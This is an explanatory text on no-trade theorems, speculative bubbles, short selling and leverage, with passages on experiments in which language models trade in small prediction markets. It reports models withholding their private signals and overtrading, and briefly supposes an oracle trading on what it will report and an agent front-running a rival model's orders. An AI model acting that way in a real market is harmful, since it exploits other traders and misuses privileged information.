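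The result is narrower than its name suggests, because Galanis requires the exact valuations to be common knowledge. Suppose Ana has the information in version A, and Ben knows nothing and values the asset at 10. Somebody offers them a trade at 20. If Ana's prior makes the asset worth 25 to her when she knows that it pays 0 or 30, she wants to buy in every row, so Ben learns nothing from her acceptance and still wants to sell. Both know that each expects to gain, but Ben doesn't know Ana's exact valuation.

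The protection can also disappear as people talk. Suppose version B had a fifth possibility, that the asset pays 500, which Ana would recognize but Ben would confuse with 30 or 90. The condition now holds, so they can't trade at first. When Ana announces that she values the asset at 45, Ben learns that it doesn't pay 500, which puts them back in version B, where they can disagree forever.

One of Galanis's applications is to oracles, services that report outside events to a blockchain so that programs there can make payments. Because users are anonymous, an oracle may also be trading on what it is about to report. AI agents with access to different databases could raise the same problem. If everybody knows that one agent's data can separate good outcomes from bad, the others have a reason to be careful even if their priors differ from that agent's. The theorem doesn't help when the agents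 don't know what data the others have.

### Can AI agents read each other's trades?

Sharing a prior doesn't prevent speculation if traders draw the wrong conclusions from each other's behaviour. Galanis tested this in 2026 by giving groups of three language models a common prior and spreading the relevant information among them.

The models traded shares that would pay £1 if a fictional company's profits exceeded a million. Whether they did depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country had passed a target. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. The rules were public, and the three traders' combined information always determined whether the shares would pay. Each trader started with £1,000, and they took turns, so each traded once in a three-round market and three times in a nine-round one.

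A program took the other side of every trade and adjusted its price by a fixed formula:

price of "yes" = e^(0.01Y) / (e^(0.01Y) + e^(0.01N))

Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold. For example, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 takes about 110 shares. Under this formula, a trader who cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to the probability they think is right. If all traders do this and reason correctly, the price reaches the truth after each has traded once.

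Galanis used four sets of rules. In the first three, each trader saw one signal. In the fourth and hardest, each saw the other traders' two signals.

| Difficulty | "Yes" shares pay if | True signals | Correct price after each trader | Median probability that the final price gave the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
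| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the hardest market, the third trader has to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees two yeses but doesn't know their own signal, so they set the price at 0.5. If they had seen two noes, they would have known the shares were worthless and set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that the second and third signals aren't both no. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. The third trader can now work out their own signal. If it were no, the second trader would have seen it, worked out that their own was yes, and raised the price to 1. The second trader didn't, so the third trader's signal must be yes, and the shares are worth nothing.

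This is a version of a well-known puzzle about girls who can see everyone's hat but their own. When Galanis asked about the puzzle separately, the models could describe it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognized it in the market.

The first wave, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. The medians in the table don't show some very large errors. In the hardest markets, 30% of final prices were within 0.1 of the wrong answer. Teams with low scores on a general index of AI ability drifted towards a price of 0.75 in both of the harder markets. The shares were worth 1 in one and 0 in the other, so these teams were more accurate in the first only by luck. Teams with higher scores made fewer of these errors, but their typical market was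 no more accurate.

Longer markets, public comments and instructions to plan ahead made no detectable difference. Three honest comments would have revealed the answer, but the models often withheld their signals, especially in the harder markets. They were more forthcoming in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds, even in nine-round markets, which continued after rounds 3 and 6. When Galanis told the models the results from the first wave in another 1,728 markets, they became more secretive and their prices got no better.

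The experiment doesn't directly test whether AI agents would refuse to trade with each other. The program always offers them a trade and starts from a price that ignores their information, so they should trade at first. Once everyone has traded correctly, they have no reason to continue, so perfect reasoners would have bought and sold between 990 and 1,210 shares per market on average, depending on the rules. The first-wave models averaged 1,859. Compared with three-round markets, six-round markets had about 540 more shares traded and nine-round markets about 1,040 more, although the extra rounds should not have increased trading.

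The average trader also lost £46, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit overall. Any trader could have avoided a loss by doing nothing. These agents had the same prior and were told in the rules what kind of information the others had, but they still made trades they should have declined. So mistaken inference can produce some of the excess trading that economists often attribute to different priors.

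In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the four most capable first-wave teams in three of the four settings. Their final price was within 0.1 of the truth in 81% of easy markets (66% for those teams), 100% of medium ones (87%) and 51% of hard ones (44%). In the hardest markets, the figure was 17%, against 22% for those four teams and 19% for the first wave as a whole. But the newer models were confidently wrong in only 10% of the hardest markets, a third of the first-wave rate, and 66% of these markets ended close to 0.5.

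Their average volume was 1,105 shares, about what perfect reasoners would have traded, although in the hardest markets they mostly didn't find the right price. A trader who avoids strong positions because it can't work out what others know isn't reasoning as Milgrom and Stokey assume. But for speculation, that caution may matter more than the failure to work out what others know, because a hesitant trader has less reason to bet heavily against anyone.

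People seem to have similar limits. Galanis cites experiments by Terri Kneeland in which 93% of people behaved rationally, but only 44% also reasoned correctly through two layers of other people's rationality, and 22% through three. Galanis notes that new AI models are released almost every quarter, so the result for the hardest market may already be out of date.

### Would equal computing power make agents trade?

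Li and Deng (2025) find in *Will AI Trade?* that limited computing power could cause trade by itself, without private information or different priors. Their main result covers agents that have nearly equal computing power and always use all of it. Such agents can trade only if their power is exactly equal, which reverses the usual expectation that differences lead to trade.

In Li and Deng's model, two agents play a simple game repeatedly. Each chooses a sequence of moves at the start and repeats it forever, and an agent with more computing power can use a longer sequence. At first, Li and Deng require each agent to use the longest sequence it can. They look for pairs of sequences that approach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that the amount either agent could gain by changing only its own sequence shrinks to zero as both agents become more powerful.

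They illustrate the result with Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. The first player scores 1 if the coins match, the second scores 1 if they differ, and the loser scores 0. Suppose the first player repeats heads-tails and the second repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in one sequence meets each move in the other exactly once, so neither player can time its moves to exploit the other, and both average ½. The first could raise its average to ⅔ by always showing tails, but longer sequences can make such gains as small as we like.

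If the two sequences have the same length, the same pairs of moves repeat in every cycle. At least one player averages ½ or less and could switch to a sequence that wins every round, gaining at least ½ however powerful the agents become. So they never reach an equilibrium. Li and Deng prove that agents with nearly equal power can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal. If agents may also use shorter sequences than their power allows, one of them can always gain at least ⅓ in Matching Pennies by switching, whether or not their power is equal.

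Li and Deng's mathematics doesn't establish anything about trade. They treat equilibrium as "no trade" and its absence as trade, reasoning that agents without an equilibrium would keep changing their strategies. But their model has no asset or price, and its agents choose their sequences once and never react to what happens. Equilibrium also doesn't rule out trade. The investors in Harrison and Kreps's model are in equilibrium and still trade because their priors differ.

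More seriously, the players of Matching Pennies can't decline to play, whereas the no-trade theorems are about people who can. Suppose we add a third move, "refuse", which gives each player ½ if either uses it. If both always refuse, neither can gain by changing moves, because the other's refusal still fixes the payoffs at ½. Never trading is therefore an equilibrium, whether or not the players have equal computing power. So the instability that Li and Deng found does not show that two agents who are free to refuse would start to bet.

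Their agents are also completely predictable, since a machine with finite memory and no outside source of randomness must eventually repeat itself. But an AI trading agent can draw random numbers from outside and respond to new prices, as the models in Galanis's markets did when they received the trading history each round. Predictability could still be a problem for copies of one model, because an agent that runs its rival's model with the same instructions and data may be able to guess the rival's next order and trade ahead of it.

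## How do different priors push a price above every trader's own valuation?

Traders with different priors may bet against each other, and their disagreement can also raise the price of what they trade. The size of the increase depends mainly on whether pessimists can sell short and whether they may later become optimists.

### When pessimists stay out of the market

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that disagreement raises stock prices when short selling is difficult. Bart and Masse (1981) explain in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* that, in his view, a stock's price reflects only the expectations of the most optimistic minority, who trade it.

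Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, turn this argument into a formula. Suppose investors' estimates of what an asset will pay range evenly from m − k to m + k. The investors dislike risk, so if they all agreed, they would hold the whole supply only at a price some amount d below the average estimate m. With free short selling, the price is m − d however much they disagree, because the pessimists' sales offset the optimists' purchases. If nobody can sell short and k is larger than d, the price is

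p = m + k − 2√(kd)

If the average estimate is 50 and d is 5, the price with free short selling is 45. When short selling is banned, the price depends on how widely estimates spread around that same average. It is 50 if they range from 30 to 70, and 65 if they range from 5 to 95. In the second case, only the most optimistic third of investors own any of the asset. If k is smaller than d, the ban doesn't change the price, because even the most pessimistic investor wants to own some of the asset at 45.

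Evidence from the stock market is mixed. If Miller was right, stocks that analysts disagree about should be overpriced and earn less afterwards. Diether and colleagues found in 2002 that they did earn less. But *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* used a measure of disagreement meant to exclude the effects of uncertainty, and found that stocks with more disagreement earned more.

Limits on short selling do not inflate prices by themselves. Scheinkman and Xiong cite a 1987 model by Diamond and Verrecchia in which traders share a prior but have different information. The limits make the price adjust more slowly to bad news, but the price isn't too high on average, because traders allow for the bad news that others couldn't act on.

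Miller's argument also does not produce a bubble in Werner's strict sense. The investors who own the asset at a price of 65 think it will pay between 65 and 95, so they would be happy to keep it.

### A price that nobody would pay to keep

Harrison and Kreps showed that a price can exceed every investor's valuation when investors can trade more than once. In their example, an asset pays either 0 or 1 each period, and a payment of 1 next period is worth 0.75 today. Two groups of investors, A and B, have the same information. Both think the chance of a payment depends only on whether the asset has just paid, but they disagree about the odds.

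| Last payment | Chance that the next payment is 1, according to A | Chance that the next payment is 1, according to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Group B thinks payments come in runs, while group A thinks one payment makes another less likely. Nobody minds risk, nobody can sell short, and each group has enough money to buy the whole supply.

Consider first what the asset is worth to people who must keep it forever. Write V₀ for its value after a payment of 0 and V₁ for its value after a payment of 1. For group A,

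V₀ = 0.75 × [½V₀ + ½(1 + V₁)]

V₁ = 0.75 × [⅔V₀ + ⅓(1 + V₁)]

The solution is V₀ = 4/3 (about 1.33) and V₁ = 11/9 (1.22). The same calculation with group B's odds gives 16/11 (1.45) and 21/11 (1.91). B values the asset more highly in both cases, which might suggest that B would always own it, at those prices.

But group A can profit from those prices. An A investor can buy after a 0, wait until the asset pays, and then sell to B at 1.91. By A's odds this plan is worth 1.75, so competition among A investors drives the price after a 0 up to at least 1.75. Now B has a plan too, which is to buy after a 1, wait for a 0, and sell to A at 1.75. That makes the asset worth 2.03 to B after a 1, so A would pay 1.82 after a 0, and so on. Each increase is about a quarter of the one before, and the process ends at prices p₀ and p₁ that satisfy

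p₀ = 0.75 × [½p₀ + ½(1 + p₁)]

p₁ = 0.75 × [¼p₀ + ¾(1 + p₁)]

The first equation uses A's odds because A buys after a 0, and the second uses B's because B buys after a 1. They simplify to p₀ = 0.6(1 + p₁) and p₁ = (3p₀ + 9)/7, so p₀ is 24/13 and p₁ is 27/13. (Harrison and Kreps print the second price as 2.04, but 27/13 is 2.08.)

| | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A if kept forever | 1.33 | 1.22 |
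| Value to B if kept forever | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Price | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| Owner | A | B |
| Most that the other group would pay | 1.69 | 1.69 |

The price is 27% above the highest valuation after a 0 and 9% above it after a 1. After a 0, group A pays 1.85 for an asset it values at 1.33, because it expects B to be too optimistic the next time the asset pays. After a 1, group B pays 2.08 for an asset it values at 1.91, because it expects A to be too optimistic after the next 0. Each group plans to profit from what it sees as the other's mistake, and the asset changes hands whenever the payment switches between 0 and 1. An A investor who bought at 1.85 and never sold would expect to lose 0.51.

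This can happen even when traders know the asset's last day, although a known last day prevents it when they share a prior. Suppose the asset will make only two more payments and has just paid 0. After the next payment, nobody can profit from reselling, so the price will equal the higher of the two groups' valuations, which is 0.38 if that payment is 0 and 0.56 if it is 1. Today, group A will pay 0.73, planning to sell to group B if the next payment is 1. Neither group would pay more than 0.61 to keep the asset for both payments, so a single chance to resell is enough for a bubble.

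The investors need to know what the price will be after each possible payment, which Harrison and Kreps call a "heroic assumption". The investors agree about those prices and disagree only about how likely each one is.

### Why beliefs keep crossing

Harrison and Kreps do not explain where their investors' beliefs come from, but Scheinkman and Xiong offered an explanation in *Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* (2003). In their model, an asset's payments depend on a hidden quantity that changes over time, such as the company's profitability. Investors estimate it from the payments and two public signals. The signals are equally good, but group A overestimates how closely the first one tracks changes in profitability, and group B does the same with the second. Each group knows how the other interprets the signals and always thinks the other is wrong. Because the groups react differently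 to new signals, the one that is more optimistic today may be less optimistic next month.

The owner sells when the other group's estimate is far enough above their own. The buyer gets the future payments and also the right to sell the asset back later, so the price includes the value of a whole chain of resales. Just after a sale, the bubble b, meaning the amount by which the buyer has overpaid by their own estimate, is

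b = (G − c) × D/(1 − D)

G is how much more the payments are worth to the buyer than to the seller, c is the cost of selling, and D is the value today of receiving 1 at the next sale. The formula follows from b = D × (G − c + b), because the next seller will gain G − c and also collect the next buyer's overpayment, which is again b.

Suppose selling is free. If owners wait until G is 10, which takes long enough that D is 0.5, the bubble is 10. If they sell as soon as G reaches 1, sales might be so frequent that D is 0.92, which makes the bubble 11.5. Owners do best by selling the moment the two estimates cross. Each sale then brings almost no profit, but in this model, estimates that have crossed once will cross again infinitely many times in the next instant, so the tiny profits add up to a substantial bubble.

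*Overconfidence and speculative bubbles* predicts that bubbles come with heavy trading and volatile prices, because fluctuating disagreement makes the right to resell more valuable and leads to more sales. The value of that right also rises and falls with the disagreement, which adds to the ordinary movements in the price. Scheinkman and Xiong had in mind the internet boom of 1998–2000, when internet stocks made up 6% of the value of the American stock market but 20% of its trading volume.

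The table shows how the size of the bubble depends on the rest of the model. Some of these results come from an earlier draft, Scheinkman and Xiong's *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2002), which represents overconfidence slightly differently.

| What increases | Bubble | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Larger | The gap between the groups' estimates varies more |
| Information in the two signals | Larger | The groups have more to disagree about |
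| Information in the payments | Smaller | Both groups interpret the payments in the same way |
| Variability of profitability | Larger | Estimates move further |
| Interest rate | Smaller | Future resale profits are worth less today |
| Chance that the groups will come to agree | Smaller | The chain of resales may end early |
| Cost of trading | Slightly smaller | Owners sell less often but gain more each time |

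The last row bears on proposals to calm markets by taxing trades. When trading is almost free, even a small tax greatly reduces how often people trade, because owners wait for a wider gap between the estimates. But waiting also makes each sale more profitable, which offsets much of the effect on the bubble. In the 2002 draft, Scheinkman and Xiong estimated that a tax of about 1.3% would shrink the bubble by only about 10%. They based the degree of overconfidence on an experiment in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the ranges contained it only 60% of the time. The estimate is rough, but it may help explain why houses have bubbles too, even though they are expensive to trade.

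The model may also explain how part of a company can be worth more than the whole. Suppose a company has two subsidiaries, and whatever one gains the other loses. Investors can then disagree strongly about the value of each subsidiary but have no reason to disagree about the parent, so only the subsidiaries' shares have a bubble. For over two months in early 2000, the technology company 3Com was worth less than the shares it owned in its subsidiary Palm. Scheinkman and Xiong acknowledge that they have not shown that investors disagreed less about 3Com than about Palm.

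A trader without these biases might not bring the price down. According to the draft, such a trader would know that the groups' estimates vary more than either group expects, and so would put a higher value on the right to resell. The trader might therefore outbid the current owner even while being slightly less optimistic about the payments. This is only a suggestion, because the model does not include any such traders.

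### What free short selling changes

In Harrison and Kreps's example, the asset costs 2.08 after a 1, but group A thinks it is worth at most 1.69. If A investors could sell it short, they would expect to make 0.38 per unit. Their selling would push the price below 2.08, which would reduce what A could hope to get by buying after a 0 and reselling to B. Group B would likewise sell short after a 0, when it would expect to make 0.15 per unit. Short sales by either group would therefore reduce the value of both groups' resale options.

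These investors don't mind risk and have unlimited money, so with free short selling they would want to make infinitely large bets, and no price could balance buying and selling. Investors who dislike risk limit the size of their positions. In the formula for Miller's argument, the price stays at 45 whether estimates range from 30 to 70 or from 5 to 95. The investor whose estimate is 95 buys, the one whose estimate is 5 sells short, and both expect to profit. In this case, lasting disagreement leads to larger bets but not a higher price.

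Prices can still be unstable if the disagreement keeps changing. In *What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility?*, Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal studied a market where one group of investors is overconfident about a public signal. These investors revise their expectations too often and are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, which makes prices too volatile. In the model in Kyle's *Beliefs Aggregation and Return Predictability* (2023), each trader trusts their own signal more than other traders' signals and bets that the others will correct their mistakes. This produces momentum, a tendency for recent price changes to continue.

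It is less clear how much short selling would be needed to remove the bubble. *Shorting in Speculative Markets* notes that in models based on Harrison and Kreps's, where short selling is banned and investors don't mind risk, the resale option guarantees a price above what people would pay to buy and hold the asset. Harrison and Kreps believed that speculation would survive without the ban but would be harder to see. Scheinkman and Xiong expected their results to hold with some short selling, as long as owners could still profit from other people's optimism.

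### Bubbles among students and professionals

The theory is hard to test on real markets because nobody knows an asset's fundamental value. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, avoided this problem by running 116 experimental markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. Groups of about eight people traded shares in a fictitious company over 20 two-minute periods. A share paid 1.2 or 1.6 each period with equal probability and could be exchanged for 28 at the end, while cash earned 5% interest. A share was therefore worth 28 to a risk-neutral trader in every period, and the traders had enough information to work this out.

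Weitzel and colleagues varied how much cash the traders had and whether they could sell short. The table gives the median overpricing, averaged over all periods of each market.

| Cash in the market, compared with the value of the shares | Short selling | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | No | 3% | 10% |
| Rises from equal to about 10 times | Yes | 7% | 14% |
| Rises from equal to about 10 times | No | 13% | 48% |
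| About 10 times throughout | No | 58% | 309% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether traders could sell short, so they are direct evidence that short selling reduces overpricing. The extra cash also mattered. Weitzel and colleagues counted a market as a bubble only if its price rose unusually high, unusually steeply, and then crashed. By this standard, 25% of the professionals' markets and 58% of the students' markets in the last two rows had bubbles. In the first two rows, bubbles occurred in none of the 18 professional markets and one of the 24 student markets.

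The professionals did about as well as the students on most tests of reasoning, so their advantage did not seem to come from intelligence. It also did not seem to come from knowing that they were trading with other professionals. In 10 other markets, professionals traded with each other without being told so, and only 3 of these markets had bubbles, compared with 7 of 10 student markets run the same way. When four professionals traded with four students, 4 of 10 markets had bubbles.

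Weitzel and colleagues measured disagreement by asking every trader in each period to forecast the average price for that period and the next two, and they paid traders for accuracy. In bubble markets, shares were more overpriced when forecasts differed more, and this association was about four times as strong for professionals as for students. There was almost no association in other markets.

Weitzel and colleagues conclude that differing beliefs about future prices drive overpricing. The evidence for this is weaker because they assigned the cash and the right to sell short but not the beliefs, and a rapidly rising price might itself make forecasts diverge. Also, investors in Harrison and Kreps's model disagree about what the asset will pay but agree on what its price will be after each payment, whereas traders in the experiment knew the odds of each payment and disagreed about what other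 people would do. So the experiment supports the idea that people overpay because they hope to resell, but it doesn't directly test whether different priors about an asset's payments cause a bubble.

### What AI traders would need

AI agents could create this kind of bubble only if they interpreted the same news differently and kept doing so after seeing each other's prices. Two language models might do this if, for example, one consistently gave more weight to a company's sales figures and the other to customer complaints. The agents need not be overconfident, because different priors are enough in Harrison and Kreps's model.

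The agents would also have to take turns being the optimist. A permanent optimist, such as an agent whose owner tells it to assume that technology shares always recover, is not enough to push the price above every valuation. Suppose we replace group B with investors who always put the chance of a payment at 3/4. They value the asset at 2.25, buy all of it, and never sell. Group A thinks the price is far too high, but it equals the buyers' own valuation.

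In the original example, B's long-run valuation is higher than A's after either payment, but there is still a bubble because the group that is more optimistic about the next payment changes. An experimenter who found that one model always valued a share more highly than another could not rule out a resale bubble without also testing how the two respond to news.

The agents would need to be willing to buy for resale. If their owners told them never to pay more than their own estimate of an asset's future payments, the prices in the example would stay at 1.45 and 1.91. Agents that plan to resell need to predict what others will pay after good or bad news. They could learn the usual reaction to news from past prices, so this may be easier than the task in Galanis's markets, where the models had to work out what others knew.

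Limits on short selling could come from the agents' owners as well as from the market. A short seller's possible losses have no upper limit, so a cautious owner might forbid an agent to borrow shares. If most owners did this, pessimistic agents would stay out even where the market's rules allowed them to sell short. Other traders could still bring the price down, unless AI agents made up most of the market.

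Finally, the optimists need enough money. QuantEcon's *Asset Pricing III*, a lecture on Harrison and Kreps's model, also considers limits on how much investors can borrow to buy the asset. If neither group can afford the whole supply, both must own some of it, so the price falls to what the less optimistic group will pay. If investors also look only one period ahead, the price in the example is 1 after either payment, less than either group thinks the asset is worth. A single agent with a small brokerage account could not support a bubble, but thousands of accounts running the same model with similar instructions might together have as much money as one of Harrison and Kreps's groups. They would then bid against each other until the price reached the most that any of them would pay.

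## How do different priors lead to heavy trading, borrowing and crashes?

In Harrison and Kreps's model, investors buy with their own money and trade only when the asset's payment changes. In real markets, people trade much more often, and many borrow to do it. Different priors help explain both the frequent trading and the borrowing, and borrowing can make a price fall much further than the news alone would justify.

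### Why a change in disagreement produces trade

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only investors in a company with 200 shares. Both dislike risk, so each will hold more shares only if the price is further below their own valuation. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives a standard formula for the number of shares such an investor wants, which without interest is

z = (v − p)/(aσ²)

Here v is what the investor expects a share to be worth, p is the price, a measures how much they dislike risk, and σ² measures how uncertain the share's value is. If aσ² is 0.1, the investor wants 10 shares for each unit by which v exceeds p.

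Ana values a share at 60 and Ben values it at 50. At a price of 45, Ana wants 150 shares and Ben wants 50, which together are all of the company's shares. Once they hold those amounts, they have no reason to trade again, although they still disagree. Then the company announces that it has cut its prices and sold more goods. The table shows two ways they might react.

| | Ana's valuation | Ben's valuation | Price | Ana's shares | Ben's shares | Shares traded |
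|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 60 | 50 | 45 | 150 | 50 | |
| Ana sees weak demand, Ben sees new customers | 52 | 58 | 45 | 70 | 130 | 80 |
| Both see new customers | 68 | 58 | 53 | 150 | 50 | 0 |

If Ana and Ben read the news differently, 40% of the company changes hands and the price doesn't move, but if they read it the same way, the price rises by 8 and nobody trades. In this example, Ana always holds 100 shares plus 5 times the amount by which her valuation exceeds Ben's. The gap between their valuations therefore determines what they own, and they trade only when it changes. They disagree less after the first announcement than before it (by 6 instead of 10), but Ben's valuation is now the higher one, so the gap has moved by 16 and they trade 80 shares.

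*Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race* (Harris and Raviv, 1993) models traders who share prior beliefs and receive the same news but interpret it differently. These traders do have different priors if a prior includes a view about how to read future evidence. In the model, large price changes come with heavy trading, and heavy trading tends to persist. Price rises tend to precede falls, whereas Kyle's model, also based on disagreement, predicts momentum. Price patterns are therefore a poor way to tell whether traders have different priors, so economists have looked for more direct evidence.

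Forecasts can provide some evidence that traders interpret the same news differently. Suppose that after an announcement, Ana's forecast falls from 60 to 52 while Ben's rises from 50 to 58. If both had thought the announcement pointed to the same value, whether 56 or any other, each would have moved towards that value without passing it. No single value fits both changes, so Ana and Ben must have interpreted the announcement differently, unless one of them also learned something else.

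Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, found that stockbrokers' analysts revised their earnings forecasts in ways that seem inconsistent with everyone interpreting news identically. They argued that the relation between trading volume and returns around public announcements is also inconsistent with identical interpretation. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, measured disagreement by how analysts changed their annual forecasts after a company's quarterly results. Their evidence supports Kandel and Pearson's argument that trading reflects different interpretations when it comes with only a small price change. However, analysts are not the people who trade, and they may pick up private information between forecasts. Experimenters who study AI traders can avoid both problems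 by asking each trader for its forecast and controlling what it reads.

### What traders learn from a falling price

When Ben can't sell short and owns nothing, his opinion has little effect on the price, but he still holds it. *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes* (Hong and Stein, 2003) shows how opinions like his could be revealed later, all at once. In the model, some investors can't sell short and rely too much on their own information. There are also rational arbitrageurs, who can sell short and try to work out what everyone else knows.

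Suppose Ben has seen a bad report about an asset that costs 60. The arbitrageurs notice that he isn't buying, so they know he values it at less than 60, but he might value it at 50 or at 20. They make their best guess at how bad his report was. Then Ana, who holds the asset, receives bad news of her own and sells, and the price drops to 48. If Ben now buys, the arbitrageurs learn that his report was only mildly bad, and the price steadies. If he still doesn't buy, they learn that it was worse than they had guessed, so they lower the price again even though no further news has arrived.

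None of this happens when the price rises, because Ben stays out at 60, 70 and 80, and the arbitrageurs learn nothing new from his absence. The model therefore produces sudden falls more often than sudden jumps. It also helps to explain why large price movements often come without important news, and why different companies' shares move together more closely in a falling market. Hong and Stein made the testable prediction that the tendency towards sudden falls should be strongest when trading volume is high.

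The crash in this model doesn't need a bubble. The arbitrageurs can sell short, so they keep the price from being too high on average, but they can't find out how pessimistic Ben is until the price reaches a level at which he might buy. Besides different priors, the model needs Ben to know something that the others don't. If he were a pessimist with no report, the arbitrageurs would have no reason to care why he wasn't buying.

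### Buying with borrowed money

An optimist with 25 in cash can buy an asset costing 100 by borrowing the other 75 and offering the asset as security, or collateral. If the price rises by 10%, the optimist gains 40% on the original 25. If it falls by 25%, the optimist has nothing left. Economists call this use of borrowed money leverage.

Geanakoplos (2009), in *The Leverage Cycle*, argues that changes in how much people can borrow against an asset make its price rise and fall. In his example, an asset pays 20 if two pieces of news are both bad and 100 otherwise. Investors disagree about how likely each piece of news is to be good, with estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The first piece of news doesn't change anyone's estimate for the second. Each investor starts with one unit of the asset and 100 in cash. Nobody can sell short, loans last until the next piece of news, and the interest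 rate is zero.

In this example, nobody borrows more than the collateral is certain to cover. The table shows what happens if the first piece of news is bad.

| | Before any news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 95 | 69 |
| Lowest possible value at the next news | 69 | 20 |
| Loan against each unit | 69 | 20 |
| Share of the price that buyers must pay themselves | 27% | 71% |
| Who owns the asset | The most optimistic 13% | The next 25% |

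At the start, lenders know that the asset will be worth at least 69 when their loans fall due, so they lend 69 against each unit. This lets the most optimistic 13% of investors buy the entire supply. Bad news then leaves their assets worth exactly what they owe, so they lose everything. The remaining investors are less optimistic, and they can borrow only 20 against each unit because the asset might now pay only 20. A quarter of all investors are now needed to buy the supply, and the least optimistic of these buyers thinks the chance of good news is only 62%. The price is what that buyer thinks the asset is worth, which is 62% of 100 plus 38% of 20, or about 69.

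Bad news lowers the price by more than 25, which is more than it lowers any investor's valuation of the asset. An investor who puts the chance of good news at h lowers their valuation by 80 × h × (1 − h), which is at most 20. The price falls further because the optimists lose money and loans become smaller, so the asset passes to people who always valued it less.

Everyone in the example knows at the start that bad news would take the price to 69, but the optimists borrow anyway because they think bad news is unlikely. After bad news, lenders lend less because the asset's value at the next news could be anywhere from 20 to 100 instead of from 69 to 100, not because they panic. Bad news that showed the asset would pay exactly 69 would have the opposite effect, because lenders could then safely lend the full price.

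Lending conditions changed about this much around the 2008 financial crisis. Geanakoplos reports that buyers of $2.5 trillion of the mortgage securities at its centre had to put up about 6% of the price themselves in 2006 and over 80% in 2009. These figures fit the model, but they don't show how much of the fall in prices came from tighter lending, since lenders also had good reason to expect more defaults. Geanakoplos concludes that governments should regulate leverage as well as interest rates.

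### Which optimists can borrow?

An optimist usually has to borrow from somebody less optimistic, because anyone equally optimistic would rather buy the asset than lend. Simsek (2012), in *Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints*, shows that the lender's doubts restrain some optimists much more than others, depending on whether they think bad outcomes are unlikely or think good outcomes could be very good.

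In Simsek's example, an asset will pay between 50 and 150. The lenders think every amount in that range is equally likely, so they value it at 100. The two kinds of optimist in the table both value it at 110.

| Asset pays | Chance according to lenders | Chance according to downside optimists | Chance according to upside optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 83 | 33% | 13% | 33% |
| 83 to 117 | 33% | 43% | 3% |
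| 117 to 150 | 33% | 43% | 63% |

Suppose a borrower promises to repay 80 and puts up the asset as collateral. If the asset pays less than 80, the borrower defaults and the lender gets the asset. The lenders think this will happen 30% of the time and expect to receive 75.5, so they lend that much. Upside optimists agree with the lenders about bad outcomes and also expect to repay 75.5, so the loan seems free to them. Downside optimists think they will default only 12% of the time and expect to repay 78.2, so the loan seems to cost them 3.6% in interest, although the true interest rate is zero.

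Downside optimists therefore borrow less. Suppose the optimists have 25.3 in cash for each unit of the asset. Simsek's equations then give these results:

| | Downside optimists | Upside optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Promised repayment | 80 | 90 |
| Amount borrowed | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Own cash | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Price of the asset | 100.8 | 107.3 |

Both kinds value the asset at 10 more than the lenders do, but downside optimists raise the price by less than 1 and upside optimists raise it by more than 7. The general formula for the price is

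p = F × L + (1 − F) × H

The price is F × L + (1 − F) × H, where F is the lenders' probability of default, L is what the lenders expect the asset to pay if the borrower defaults, and H is what the optimists expect it to pay if the borrower doesn't. With downside optimists, the price is 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 116.1 = 100.8. The formula doesn't include the optimists' own estimate of the chance of default, so a lower estimate doesn't raise the price.

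This complicates Miller's argument that more disagreement raises prices when short selling is difficult. If optimists have to borrow, more disagreement about how good the good outcomes will be still raises the price, but more disagreement about the outcomes in which borrowers default lowers it, because lenders become more reluctant to lend.

The two kinds of optimism still affect the price differently when short sales are allowed. A short seller borrows the asset, leaves cash as collateral, and will default if the asset ends up worth more than the cash. An upside optimist thinks this is quite likely, so will lend the asset only for a high fee. Disagreement about good outcomes therefore makes it easy for optimists to borrow money and hard for pessimists to borrow the asset, and both effects push the price towards the optimists' valuation. Disagreement about bad outcomes pushes the price towards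 the pessimists' valuation.

Borrowing can also enlarge a bubble that comes from the resale option. Simsek concludes in a later survey, *The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation*, that leverage can inflate speculative bubbles substantially and that the limits on leverage depend on how much downside risk people perceive. A market may therefore be most exposed when everyone agrees that a collapse is unlikely and disagrees only about how high the price could go. If lenders then start to worry about a collapse, the optimists lose their loans even if their own opinions haven't changed.

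### When traders switch to whatever worked last time

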